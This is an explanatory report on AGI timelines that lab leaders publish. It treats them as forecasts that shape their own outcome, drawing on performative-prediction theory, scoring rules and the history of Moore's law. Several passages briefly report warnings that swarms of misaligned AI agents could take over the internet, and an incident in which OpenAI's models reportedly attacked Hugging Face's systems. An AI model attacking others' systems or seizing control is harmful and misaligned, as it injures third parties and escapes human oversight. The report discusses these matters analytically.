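# When AI developers forecast the progress they themselves are driving

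## What AI developers forecast, and how a forecast can change its own outcome

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that can do most or all of the mental work that people do. A handful of companies are trying to build one, and their leaders often say in public when they expect to succeed. Unlike meteorologists, who cannot change tomorrow's rain, these leaders can influence whether their forecasts come true. They decide how much computing power to buy and what to train on it, and announcing a date in an interview can help raise the money for both.

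In this report, an insider is someone who works for, leads or has a financial stake in a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A milestone is that level of capability together with the test used to decide whether AI has reached it.

### Who makes the forecasts, and of what

The best-known insiders are Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Other senior staff also make forecasts, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as do investors and former employees. Former employees are still insiders if they have kept shares in the laboratory. They may know no more than those who have sold their shares, but they have more to gain.

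Insiders do not all agree. Early in 2025 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the news agency AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", the large language models behind systems like ChatGPT. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) contrasts his remark with the much earlier dates given by Altman and Amodei.

Amodei has given the most detailed milestone, which he prefers to call "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and it carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. It has no body. Its owners can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so he summarizes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he wrote that such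 a system might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

Hassabis still uses the term AGI. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, reports that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October two to three. Over those six months, the latest date in his forecast moved eighteen months closer, from spring 2031 to autumn 2029. The same article says he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he requires human-level cognition across "a broad range" of abilities, which is a lower bar.

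Altman has changed which milestone he forecasts. In January 2025 he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", Fortune (2025) reported. By September he was talking about models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do", and he told a German newspaper that he would be very surprised not to see them by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). That is closer to superintelligence, AI that surpasses people altogether. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to foresee what comes next (Fortune, 2026). A month later he estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space in *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). As the terms are usually used, AGI comes before the singularity, so he had put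 the two in reverse order. Latent Space says it normally avoids such talk because it is "so ill defined and unaccountable".

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft used another definition of AGI, $100 billion in profit, according to The Washington Times (2025), which cites the technology publication The Information. The definition mattered because reaching AGI, or a certain level of profit, would reportedly have let OpenAI keep more of its earnings. By September 2026, OpenAI's earnings were no longer tied to AGI in this way. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a press briefing at which reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

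The dates therefore can't be compared directly, even when they are close. Amodei's one to two years is for a system that is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, while Hassabis's two to three years is for one with human ability in all fields, or in many, depending on the report. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that meets neither definition.

### Belief, forecast, target, promise and warning

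Statements about the future of AI also differ in what the speaker is doing by making them. Five kinds of statement sound alike but need to be distinguished, because each can turn out wrong in a different way.

A person's private belief is what they actually expect, which may differ from what they find it useful to say, and outsiders can only infer it. Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to disclosing his own at the September briefing for the release of the company's model GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The company made no formal declaration that it had reached AGI.

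A public forecast is an expectation that someone states to an audience, as Hassabis did in October. It may match the speaker's private belief, but the speaker chooses the words and other people then shorten them. In the same month as Amodei's carefully hedged essay, Fortune (2026) summarised his remarks at Davos, the annual gathering of political and business leaders. According to that summary, he said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research within two, and half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. Readers of the news story saw a firmer forecast than readers of the essay, whether Amodei left out the hedges on stage or Fortune left them out of its report.

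An internal target is a plan that managers set for their own staff, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026. Managers may choose an early date to keep people working hard, so missing the target does not show that anyone's beliefs were mistaken.

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Prospective buyers read its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the core business plan in it to be "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, also known as recursive self-improvement. On this reading, Anthropic is asking investors to stake money on a claim about future AI progress. Lawyers hedge nearly everything in a prospectus, but the company is legally liable for false statements in it, which is a stricter standard than the one applied to remarks on a podcast.

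A warning describes an outcome that the speaker wants other people to prevent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents, pursuing aims their makers did not intend, could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He was responding to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning has worked, even though it looks like a failed forecast.

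Warnings can also have commercial uses. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies which have invested heavily present AI as so dangerous that only they can operate it, which leaves everyone else dependent on them. Quartz found that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". Neither observation shows that the warnings are insincere, since a person can believe in a danger and profit from describing it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks the company plays down the danger in it and tries to sound as normal as possible. If warnings were mainly a sales technique, one would expect the prospectus to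 contain the strongest ones, because its purpose is to sell shares.

A single sentence can belong to several of these kinds at once. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer", powerful AI is the likely result. The scaling laws are the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power. Amodei's sentence is a public forecast, and presumably some guide to his private belief. It is also a warning, because he goes on to say that Congress can take several years to act and to argue for binding rules. Anthropic filed its prospectus four months later, and prospective investors could read the sentence as a description of the company's future product.

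The "if" in that sentence is partly a decision by companies and their investors, because computing power grows only when somebody pays for it. A strictly conditional forecast would make such decisions explicit. For example, it would give one date if developers keep expanding at the present rate and another if they slow down.

### How a forecast acts on what it predicts

A self-influencing forecast is one whose publication changes the outcome it predicts, in either direction and by any amount. It is self-fulfilling if publication makes it come true and self-defeating if publication makes it fail. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls belief in inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It can be both if disaster is avoidable while people work to avoid it but happens once they give up. He says he warns about job losses to give policymakers and companies the best chance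 to adapt, so he would presumably be glad if those forecasts proved self-defeating.

Many forecasts may have a smaller effect, such as moving a date by some months without determining whether the forecaster turns out to be right. (A forecast that exactly matches the outcome it brings about is called a fixed point.) Measuring this shift requires knowing what would have happened if the forecast had never appeared, which is called the no-influence baseline. Nobody can observe that baseline, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

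A forecast can affect its own outcome through four channels, of which funding is the most obvious. Investors who expect AGI soon pay for more chips and electricity, which laboratories use to train more capable models, and this brings AGI nearer. Barfield notes that predictions from Altman and Amodei help to justify spending of hundreds of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times as much. The difference has to come from future customers or from further investors and lenders, and how much those investors and lenders provide will depend on what they think the models will become. Funding can also fall if investors tire of missed dates and withdraw. Insiders sometimes lower expectations, as Altman did in January 2025 amid rumours that OpenAI had already made its breakthrough in secret.

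Hiring works in a similar way. Researchers who expect AGI soon want to work where people are building it, and a laboratory that attracts more of them reaches it sooner. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge University, made the first of these points to AFP. He suggested that company leaders expect so much more than academics do because people who are optimistic about present methods are more likely to join the companies that use them. A reputation for caution also attracts recruits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in the practice after candidates told them this. His claim is about practices, not dates, and it relies on his own account. But if frank talk about danger attracts staff in the same way, some of them may later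 argue for delay, so hiring probably does less than funding to bring AGI nearer.

Racing can also bring a milestone nearer for all competitors, because a laboratory or government works faster when it hears that a rival is close. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) draws on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose to portray Amodei as believing he must get there "before the reckless do", and Hassabis as a scientist sprinting in a race he never wanted. These are second-hand character sketches, and they do not show that any particular forecast made anyone hurry. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic claims more directly in its prospectus that its business will lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

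Regulation tends to delay the milestone instead. Legislators who believe that dangerous AI is close demand tests or give the government power to block releases, and laboratories need more time to comply. In June, Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing and a government power to stop the release of unsafe models, similar to aviation regulation, and in November he added speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He argued in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety work.

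Not everyone draws that conclusion from a near date. Hassabis, whose timeline is only slightly longer, told the Wall Street Journal that laws written before people understand the technology will almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. Some listeners may not act at all. O hEigeartaigh observes that talk of superhuman AI sets off an "immune reaction" among politicians and the public because it sounds like science fiction. But a government that takes an early date seriously may decide to race, in which case the forecast speeds up development.

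Three of the channels usually bring the milestone nearer and one usually delays it, but the net effect depends on how strong each one is, since a single strict law could outweigh a great deal of investment. These forecasts raise two questions. The first is whether they shift the milestone by days or by years, and the second is how far to trust the people who make them. The Washington Times pointed to Altman's "large financial incentive" to raise expectations of his company's products, and O hEigeartaigh's remark about careers suggests that laboratories attract people who are already convinced. A discount is the adjustment a reader makes to a forecast for its author's interests, for this kind of selection and for past errors. The right discount depends partly on how much forecasts change the outcome, because an insider whose date proves right may have judged well or may have helped to bring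 the event about, and one whose warning does not come true may have been mistaken or may have persuaded people to act.

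## Theory: when a forecast alters what it predicts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that a forecast published with authority causes people to act, and their actions change the outcome and so invalidate the forecast. He thought this made social events fundamentally different from natural ones.

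Philosophers often illustrate the problem with an example about wheat. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes a 1963 version in which an economist foresees a glut and forecasts a low price. Growers believe the forecast and move so much land to other uses that the glut does not occur.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the opposite case and named it the self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a run on a sound bank in 1932. Depositors hear that the bank is about to fail, so they withdraw their money and it does fail. For Merton, such a prophecy starts out false and becomes true because people believe it.

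*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that people can make a forecast come true even when the theory behind it is mistaken, or make it fail even when the theory is sound. A forecast's success or failure is therefore weak evidence about the reasoning behind it.

### Why a published forecast can still come true

Two papers from 1954 explain why Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. Both examine whether a public forecast can change events and still be correct. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) studies market prices, while Herbert Simon's paper studies election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the one who is behind.

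Their answer relies on a response function, which gives the outcome for each forecast that might be published. If R(A) is the outcome when the forecaster announces A, the announcement is correct when R(A) = A, meaning that A is a fixed point of R.

Suppose that wheat growers who hear no forecast expect the usual $6 a bushel, plant heavily and drive the price down to $4. If an economist foresees this and publishes a forecast of $4, growers will plant so little that the price ends up at $6. But if they cut back in proportion to how far the forecast is below $6, a forecast of $5 will be correct, because they will cut back half as much and the price will end up at $5.

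The general proof for a forecast of a single number is short. Suppose that AI must reach some milestone between 2027 and 2060, and that the forecaster can announce any date A in that range. If the forecaster announces 2027, the gap between the arrival date and the announced date, R(A) − A, is zero or positive, because the milestone cannot arrive earlier. If the forecaster announces 2060, the gap is zero or negative, because the milestone cannot arrive later. If R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the announced date never make the arrival date jump, then the gap is continuous too and must equal zero for some date in the range. At that date R(A) = A, so the forecast comes true after publication. Forecasts of several quantities need a more advanced result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the conclusion is the same.

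The proof requires that R be continuous and that arrival dates stay within the range of dates the forecaster can announce. If every announcement made developers so complacent that they finished a year late, the arrival date R(A) would equal A + 1. This function is continuous, but no announced date would be right. The second condition may not hold for AI timelines, which have no natural last year because governments could in principle ban the technology indefinitely.

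Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far the audience will believe the announcement. Later economists disagreed about how often a correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies one may not exist unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one exists in most cases where forecasts defeat themselves. Harel concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases.

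For AI, it matters a lot whether the response to a forecast has jumps. Thousands of small investors, each reacting a little differently, will probably produce a fairly smooth response, but a single law or one very large investment could make the arrival date jump by years.

### Three worked examples

The following examples use invented numbers. A is the year an insider announces for some milestone, and T is the year AI reaches it.

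| Announced year (A) | Arrival (T), gradual response | Arrival (T), funding threshold | Arrival (T), regulation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2033.6 | 2030 | 2034 |
| 2030 | 2034.2 | 2030 | 2034 |
| 2031 | 2034.5 | 2036 | 2030 |
| 2036 | 2036 | 2036 | 2030 |

**Gradual response.** Suppose the milestone would arrive in 2036 if nobody made a forecast, and each year that the announced date A falls before 2036 brings the arrival date T forward by 0.3 years. Then T = 2036 − 0.3(2036 − A). If an insider announces 2028, the milestone arrives in 2036 − 0.3 × 8 = 2033.6. The forecast brings the milestone forward by 2.4 years but is still 5.6 years too early. It is self-influencing but not self-fulfilling, and only an announcement of 2036 would come true.

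The influence also makes the insider look more accurate than they were. They misjudged the no-influence baseline by eight years, but the recorded error is only 5.6 years. To correct for this, a critic would need to know the baseline. Harel suggests instead comparing forecasts from the same theory in different periods. If a theory predicted wheat prices well until growers began to act on it, and badly afterwards, their reaction is a likely cause. This can work for wheat, which has a price every year, but AGI can arrive only once.

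**Funding threshold.** Suppose instead that investors commit money only if the announced date is 2030 or earlier. The milestone arrives in 2030 with the money and in 2036 without it. Either date would be a correct forecast, so the forecaster can choose between them. A company that needs the money will prefer 2030, and its forecast will come true even though the evidence alone pointed to 2036. Moore's law, a forecast that the chip industry came to use as a schedule, may have worked partly in this way.

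Palacio-Vera's model helps explain when a forecaster has this kind of choice. It contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when the forecaster could not have predicted correctly in private. Investors who put money into AI because they expect others to do so are trackers, and a forecaster they trust needs less insight to be right.

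But investors may not take an insider's date at face value. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes a basketball team that bookmakers expect to lose by eight points. The coach tells the players that they will win by five. They know that coaches exaggerate, so they subtract five to ten points and conclude that they will probably lose narrowly. If the coach had made no prediction, they might have inferred that he expected a heavy defeat. Similarly, a laboratory that gives no date while its rivals give early ones may seem to lack confidence.

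Such a discount changes which forecasts can come true. If investors add two years to whatever date the insider announces, they read 2030 as 2032 and don't invest. To get their money, the insider has to announce 2028, and the milestone then arrives in 2030, two years later than announced. The only forecast that can still come true is 2036, the year the milestone arrives without the investment.

**Regulation threshold.** Now suppose that an alarming date leads legislators to regulate. If the insider announces 2030 or earlier, legislators pass a law that delays the milestone until 2034; otherwise they do nothing and it arrives in 2030. No single announced date can be right. A private forecast of 2030 would be correct, but announcing it triggers the law and delays the milestone. Announcing 2034 also fails, because legislators do nothing and the milestone arrives in 2030. The response function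 has no fixed point because it jumps from 2034 to 2030 without ever equaling the announced date.

Among whole-year announcements, 2031 is the most accurate. It misses by one year, and only because it is just late enough to prevent regulation. An insider who wanted time for safety work would do better to announce 2030, even though that forecast misses by four years. In this example, judging insiders by accuracy would reward the one whose forecast prevented regulation.

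Despite the jump, a forecaster can be right on average by choosing announcements at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that random forecasts can always match outcomes on average, even without continuity. In the regulation example, an insider could announce 2030 with probability one fifth and 2031 with probability four fifths. The average announcement and the average arrival would then both be 2030.8. But each announcement would still be wrong, and announcing 2030 would always lead to a later arrival than announcing 2031.

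Perdomo also proves stricter versions of this result, in which forecasts have to match outcomes within many subgroups as well as overall. Even those forecasts can be useless. If an event's probability always equals the published forecast, a forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated because the event happens half the time, but it doesn't help anyone predict when. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have been right every time. Perdomo's method also has to learn how outcomes respond to forecasts from many repeated forecasts, so it would help little with a milestone that AI reaches once.

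### Accuracy from learning and from steering

Computer scientists took up the subject in 2020, when Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded the field of performative prediction, which studies machine-learning models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model predicts that a borrower will default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which may cause the default. A prediction can also prevent the outcome, as when a hospital's model predicts that a patient will soon have to return and staff avoid this by giving extra care.

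These models make many predictions about individuals, whereas an AI timeline is one forecast addressed to everybody, but the distinction between stable and optimal forecasts applies to both. A forecast is performatively stable if nobody could improve on it by studying the results it produced. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest expected error of all possible forecasts, when each is measured against the results it would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because the evidence a stable forecast generates never contradicts it, even if another forecast would have done better.

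Another invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if a leading developer publishes a forecast of 60%. Publishing any other figure moves the true chance from 60% to a point 40% of the way towards that figure. We measure error as the squared difference between the published probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the milestone arrives and 0 if it does not.

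The forecast of 60% is stable, since the true chance after publication is also 60%. Its expected error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the developer publishes 80% instead, the true chance rises to 68%. The forecast is now 12 percentage points too high, but its expected error is slightly smaller, at 0.68 × 0.2² + 0.32 × 0.8² = 0.232. The optimal forecast here is 80%, because an event with a 68% chance is easier to predict than one with a 60% chance.

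Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide accuracy into learning, which means fitting the world as it already is, and steering, which means moving the world to where the forecast fits better. If the true chance had stayed at 60%, publishing 80% would have had an expected error of 0.28, which is 0.04 worse than the honest forecast. Raising the chance to 68% reduces the error by 0.048, so steering improves the developer's accuracy slightly more than worse learning reduces it.

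Someone who looks only at the developer's record sees the total and cannot separate the two parts. This matters when comparing insiders with outsiders, because an academic with equally good judgement but no power over chips or hiring can improve only by learning.

### Why accuracy scores can reward exaggeration

A proper scoring rule is a formula for rewarding accuracy under which forecasters expect the highest score when they report what they believe. The squared error in the last example is a proper scoring rule if a smaller error earns a higher score. Such rules are designed for events that forecasters cannot influence, such as the weather.

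*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies yes-or-no questions in which the forecast pulls the true probability towards itself, as in the example above. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast earns the top score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Under every such rule, forecasters in Chan's setting can gain by misreporting unless the event is certain, impossible or exactly 50% likely. They overstate probabilities above 50% and understate those below. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that this happens because forecasters earn points both for accuracy and for "making the outcome more predictable".

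The size of the exaggeration depends on the forecaster's influence. If the published figure pulled the true chance only a tenth of the way towards itself, the best figure in the example would be about 61% instead of 80%. Confident forecasts sometimes make an outcome less certain, for instance when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. In Chan's model of that situation, forecasters instead shade their figures towards 50%.

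Chan suggests paying the forecaster a fixed fee and penalizing them if an audit shows that they misreported. Auditors could search a company's documents for evidence of the forecaster's private beliefs. Legal liability for a prospectus works a little like this. But the model assumes that the chance of detection depends on how far the forecast is from the truth, which auditors may not know.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been published. They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which a dishonest one scores higher. This happens even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. Under fairly mild assumptions, when smooth response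 functions are drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy. If we know a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome, we can design a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as we like. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. For a human forecaster, this could mean paying millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has this imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as we demand more accuracy.

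Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. No proper scoring rule can then make the error arbitrarily small, and when the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. Someone who wants an honest answer from an influential insider therefore has a theoretical reason to ask "Will AI reach the milestone by 2030?", which has two outcomes, rather than "In which year will AI reach the milestone?", which has many, although the answer is less informative.

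To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random response functions with five possible outcomes and scored forecasts with a version of the squared-error rule. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the probabilities it led to, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. A forecaster who aimed only for a good score would therefore make a substantial error. But the response functions were artificial, and the simulation can't show how much influence any real AI forecast has.

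When several forecasts are honest, a scoring rule can also favour some of them for reasons unrelated to the public interest. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest, because depositors' reactions would make each one accurate. Under the squared-error rule, 10% and 90% earn the same expected score and 60% earns less. The rule therefore doesn't favour 10% over 90%, even though the bank would probably survive if the system predicted 10%.

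Forecasters arrive at honest forecasts if they take the world's reaction as given, ask only which figure fits it, and revise until the figure stops changing. In the gradual example, someone who starts with 2028 would revise to 2033.6, then to about 2035.3, and eventually reach 2036. Prediction markets also come close to honest forecasts if each trader is small, because a small trader cannot move the price enough to change events and so has nothing to gain from steering them. The chief executive of a leading laboratory, by contrast, can change events with a forecast and so may gain from steering them.

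These insiders are not paid according to a scoring rule, and they have much stronger reasons than a score to forecast one date over another. But according to the theory, even an insider who owned no shares and cared only about being right could gain by exaggerating.

### What conditional forecasts repair

In the regulation example, the insider could publish a conditional forecast of 2034 if legislators regulate and 2030 if they do not. Legislators may still react to the forecast, but the date given for whichever option they choose will be correct.

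Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) make the same point with a simplified Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If the forecast is that many infections are likely, officials introduce social distancing, which keeps infections low. If the forecast is reassuring, they do nothing and infections soar. A single forecast is therefore always wrong, but forecasters can be right if they give two, one with distancing and one without. Climate scientists already do this when they project temperatures separately for different levels of pollution.

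Insiders' warnings often resemble conditional forecasts but cover only what happens under one condition, not under the alternative. Amodei's forecast about the scaling laws, for example, is conditional on no slowdown, so readers must guess how much time a slowdown would gain. Rochberg observed that "If A isn't done, then B will happen" is often shorthand for a weaker claim, such as that B will become more likely, or that B would follow but people will almost certainly do A.

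A complete pair of dates can still be wrong if the forecast affects the outcome by another route. Suppose the forecast "2030 without regulation" attracts investors, whose money brings the unregulated date forward to 2029. The insider has conditioned on regulation but not on funding. Boeken and colleagues show that if one knows only which factors affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when the conditions cover every route from forecast to outcome. Regulation and funding, each treated as a yes or no, require four dates, and adding hiring and racing would bring the number to sixteen.

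Some parts of the forecast also can't be tested. If legislators regulate, nobody finds out whether the milestone would have arrived in 2030 without the law, and a forecaster can exploit this. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision-maker chooses whichever of two options has the better forecast. The first option has a 50% chance of success and the second a 25% chance. A forecaster who reports both honestly has an expected squared error of 0.25, because the decision-maker picks the first option. If the forecaster falsely gives the first option a 20% chance but still reports the second honestly, the decision-maker picks the second, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested, and the decision-maker ends up with half the chance of success.

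Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this manipulation in general, and offer two ways around the problem. One is to pay forecasters mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse decision attractive. This gives forecasters a stake in the outcome, so it works only if people agree on what a good outcome is. Insiders, investors and legislators may disagree about whether an earlier AGI is better.

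The other way is to score forecasters only on the avoidable part of their error, leaving out the part due to the event's unpredictability, so that they gain nothing by steering towards easier questions. Under the squared-error rule, separating the two parts requires at least two observations of each decision that people actually take. That might be feasible for yearly forecasts of benchmark scores or computing costs, but not for the arrival of AGI, which would happen only once.

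Finally, a conditional forecast does not tell readers which condition will hold. A hospital or pension fund that has to plan for one date needs to know how likely regulation is as well as what it would do. If the insider also publishes that probability, it is a forecast of the legislators' behaviour, which they can read before they vote.

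## Moore's law: a forecast that became an industry's schedule

Moore's law is the usual example of a technology forecast that came true because people worked to make it true. The most common version is that the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, on a computer chip will double about every two years. Gordon Moore made the first version in 1965, while he ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made chips, also called integrated circuits.

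When Electronics magazine asked Moore for a ten-year forecast, chips cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and the armed forces were the main buyers. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalls that his main message was that chips would make electronics much cheaper. He argued that, at any given time, one number of components per chip gave the lowest cost per component. Putting fewer on a chip wasted silicon, while putting on more meant losing too many chips to defects. Moore plotted a few products from 1959 onwards, the last of which was a chip that Fairchild had not yet put on sale. He saw that the number of components had doubled every year and extended the line for another decade, from about 60 to about 65,000.

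By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had founded with Robert Noyce in 1968. Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. His ten-year forecast was only one doubling too high, though the evidence for it was again an unreleased chip from his own company.

That year Moore revised the forecast. He attributed about half of the past progress to larger chips and smaller components, and the rest to clever designs that wasted less space. Intel's new memory chips, called charge-coupled devices, had almost no wasted space left, so he expected doubling to slow to once every two years. But he knew that Intel had even larger versions on the way, so he delayed the slowdown in his forecast by five years. Stray radiation corrupted the data on these chips, Intel abandoned them, and the slowdown began at once. Because Moore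 had assumed yearly doubling until 1980 and the actual rate was once every two years, his forecast for 1980 was almost six times too high. "I knew too much," Moore writes. An outsider who didn't know about the new chips would have had no reason to add the delay.

### From a magazine article to an international roadmap

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, gave the law its name and promoted it in the 1970s. Noyce brought it to a wider audience in 1977 by reproducing Moore's graph in Science and Scientific American. Readers saw about fifteen years of unbroken growth, although the graph included no chips from 1965 to 1968 because Moore had plotted only those close to the limit of what was possible.

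Industry-wide planning began when American companies were losing the memory-chip market to Japan. In 1987 they formed SEMATECH, a research consortium that the US government also supported. Spencer and Seidel (2004), who both worked there, describe its early history in *International Technology Roadmaps*. Between June 1987 and March 1988, about 20 planners from the future member companies led workshops to decide what American chip makers would need to become competitive again by 1990–1993. Participants in the workshop on lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns on silicon, concluded that companies had to choose between designs quickly because new machines took so long to develop.

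In April 1991 nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government met to ask whether chip technology could get about one generation ahead of existing forecasts by 2000. Their plan, MicroTech 2000, was well received. Many in the industry agreed that they could go faster but questioned whether it would be profitable. The Semiconductor Industry Association then formed a committee under Moore, by then Intel's chairman, to continue the work. In November 1992 it brought about 200 experts to Texas to agree on what the industry would need over the next 15 years.

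When the committee renewed this roadmap in 1994, many experts doubted that chip makers could keep quadrupling the number of components every three years. But the participants planned for another 15 years at the same pace, partly because they could not agree on how it would slow.

The Americans invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join in 1998, and together they produced the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. About 1,000 people contributed, according to *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, Kyu's study of the published documents. They issued a full revision every other year and coloured each target by readiness. White meant that manufacturers had a solution, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew of one. People in the industry called a block of red cells the "red brick wall".

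The last edition, dated 2015, appeared in 2016. But Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, counts an incomplete 2012 edition as the last official one and says that Intel and others reportedly withdrew around then.

### How a shared date can speed up the work

A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, measuring instruments and design software, mostly from different companies. Production cannot begin until all of these are ready.

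Suppose three suppliers can each finish their part in three years, or in two if they spend more. A supplier that expects the others to take three years gains nothing by finishing early, so it saves the money. If it expects them to take two, the extra spending is worthwhile, because being late would hold up the whole industry and might send customers to a competitor. Both schedules are fixed points, meaning that each comes about if everyone expects it. A trusted announcement can move everyone from the slow schedule to the fast one, but it cannot produce a one-year schedule if nobody can finish in one year.

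Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment in time. Moore and his colleagues therefore promoted the law across the industry and established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of other companies' work. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the roadmap at about $1 million a year, a small sum for an industry that expected to sell more than $135 billion of chips in 1995.

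Chip makers also had their own reasons to fear being late. Moore compares them to property developers. Silicon had sold for roughly a billion dollars an acre throughout his career, so a company that fitted fewer transistors on each acre had higher costs and slower products than its competitors. Early producers of a memory chip could also expand output and cut prices before latecomers arrived. In the late 1970s, American companies tried ambitious new techniques in their 64-kilobit memory chips, while Japanese companies improved an existing design and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983, Japanese companies had about three quarters of the world memory market. Before this competition, a delay by the few American producers would have delayed the whole generation of chips.

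Companies may also try to beat a published pace. Moore says that once they recognized that a new generation was arriving every three years, they began aiming for every two years, to get ahead of the competition. He considers this a strong example of how awareness of the trend drove the industry.

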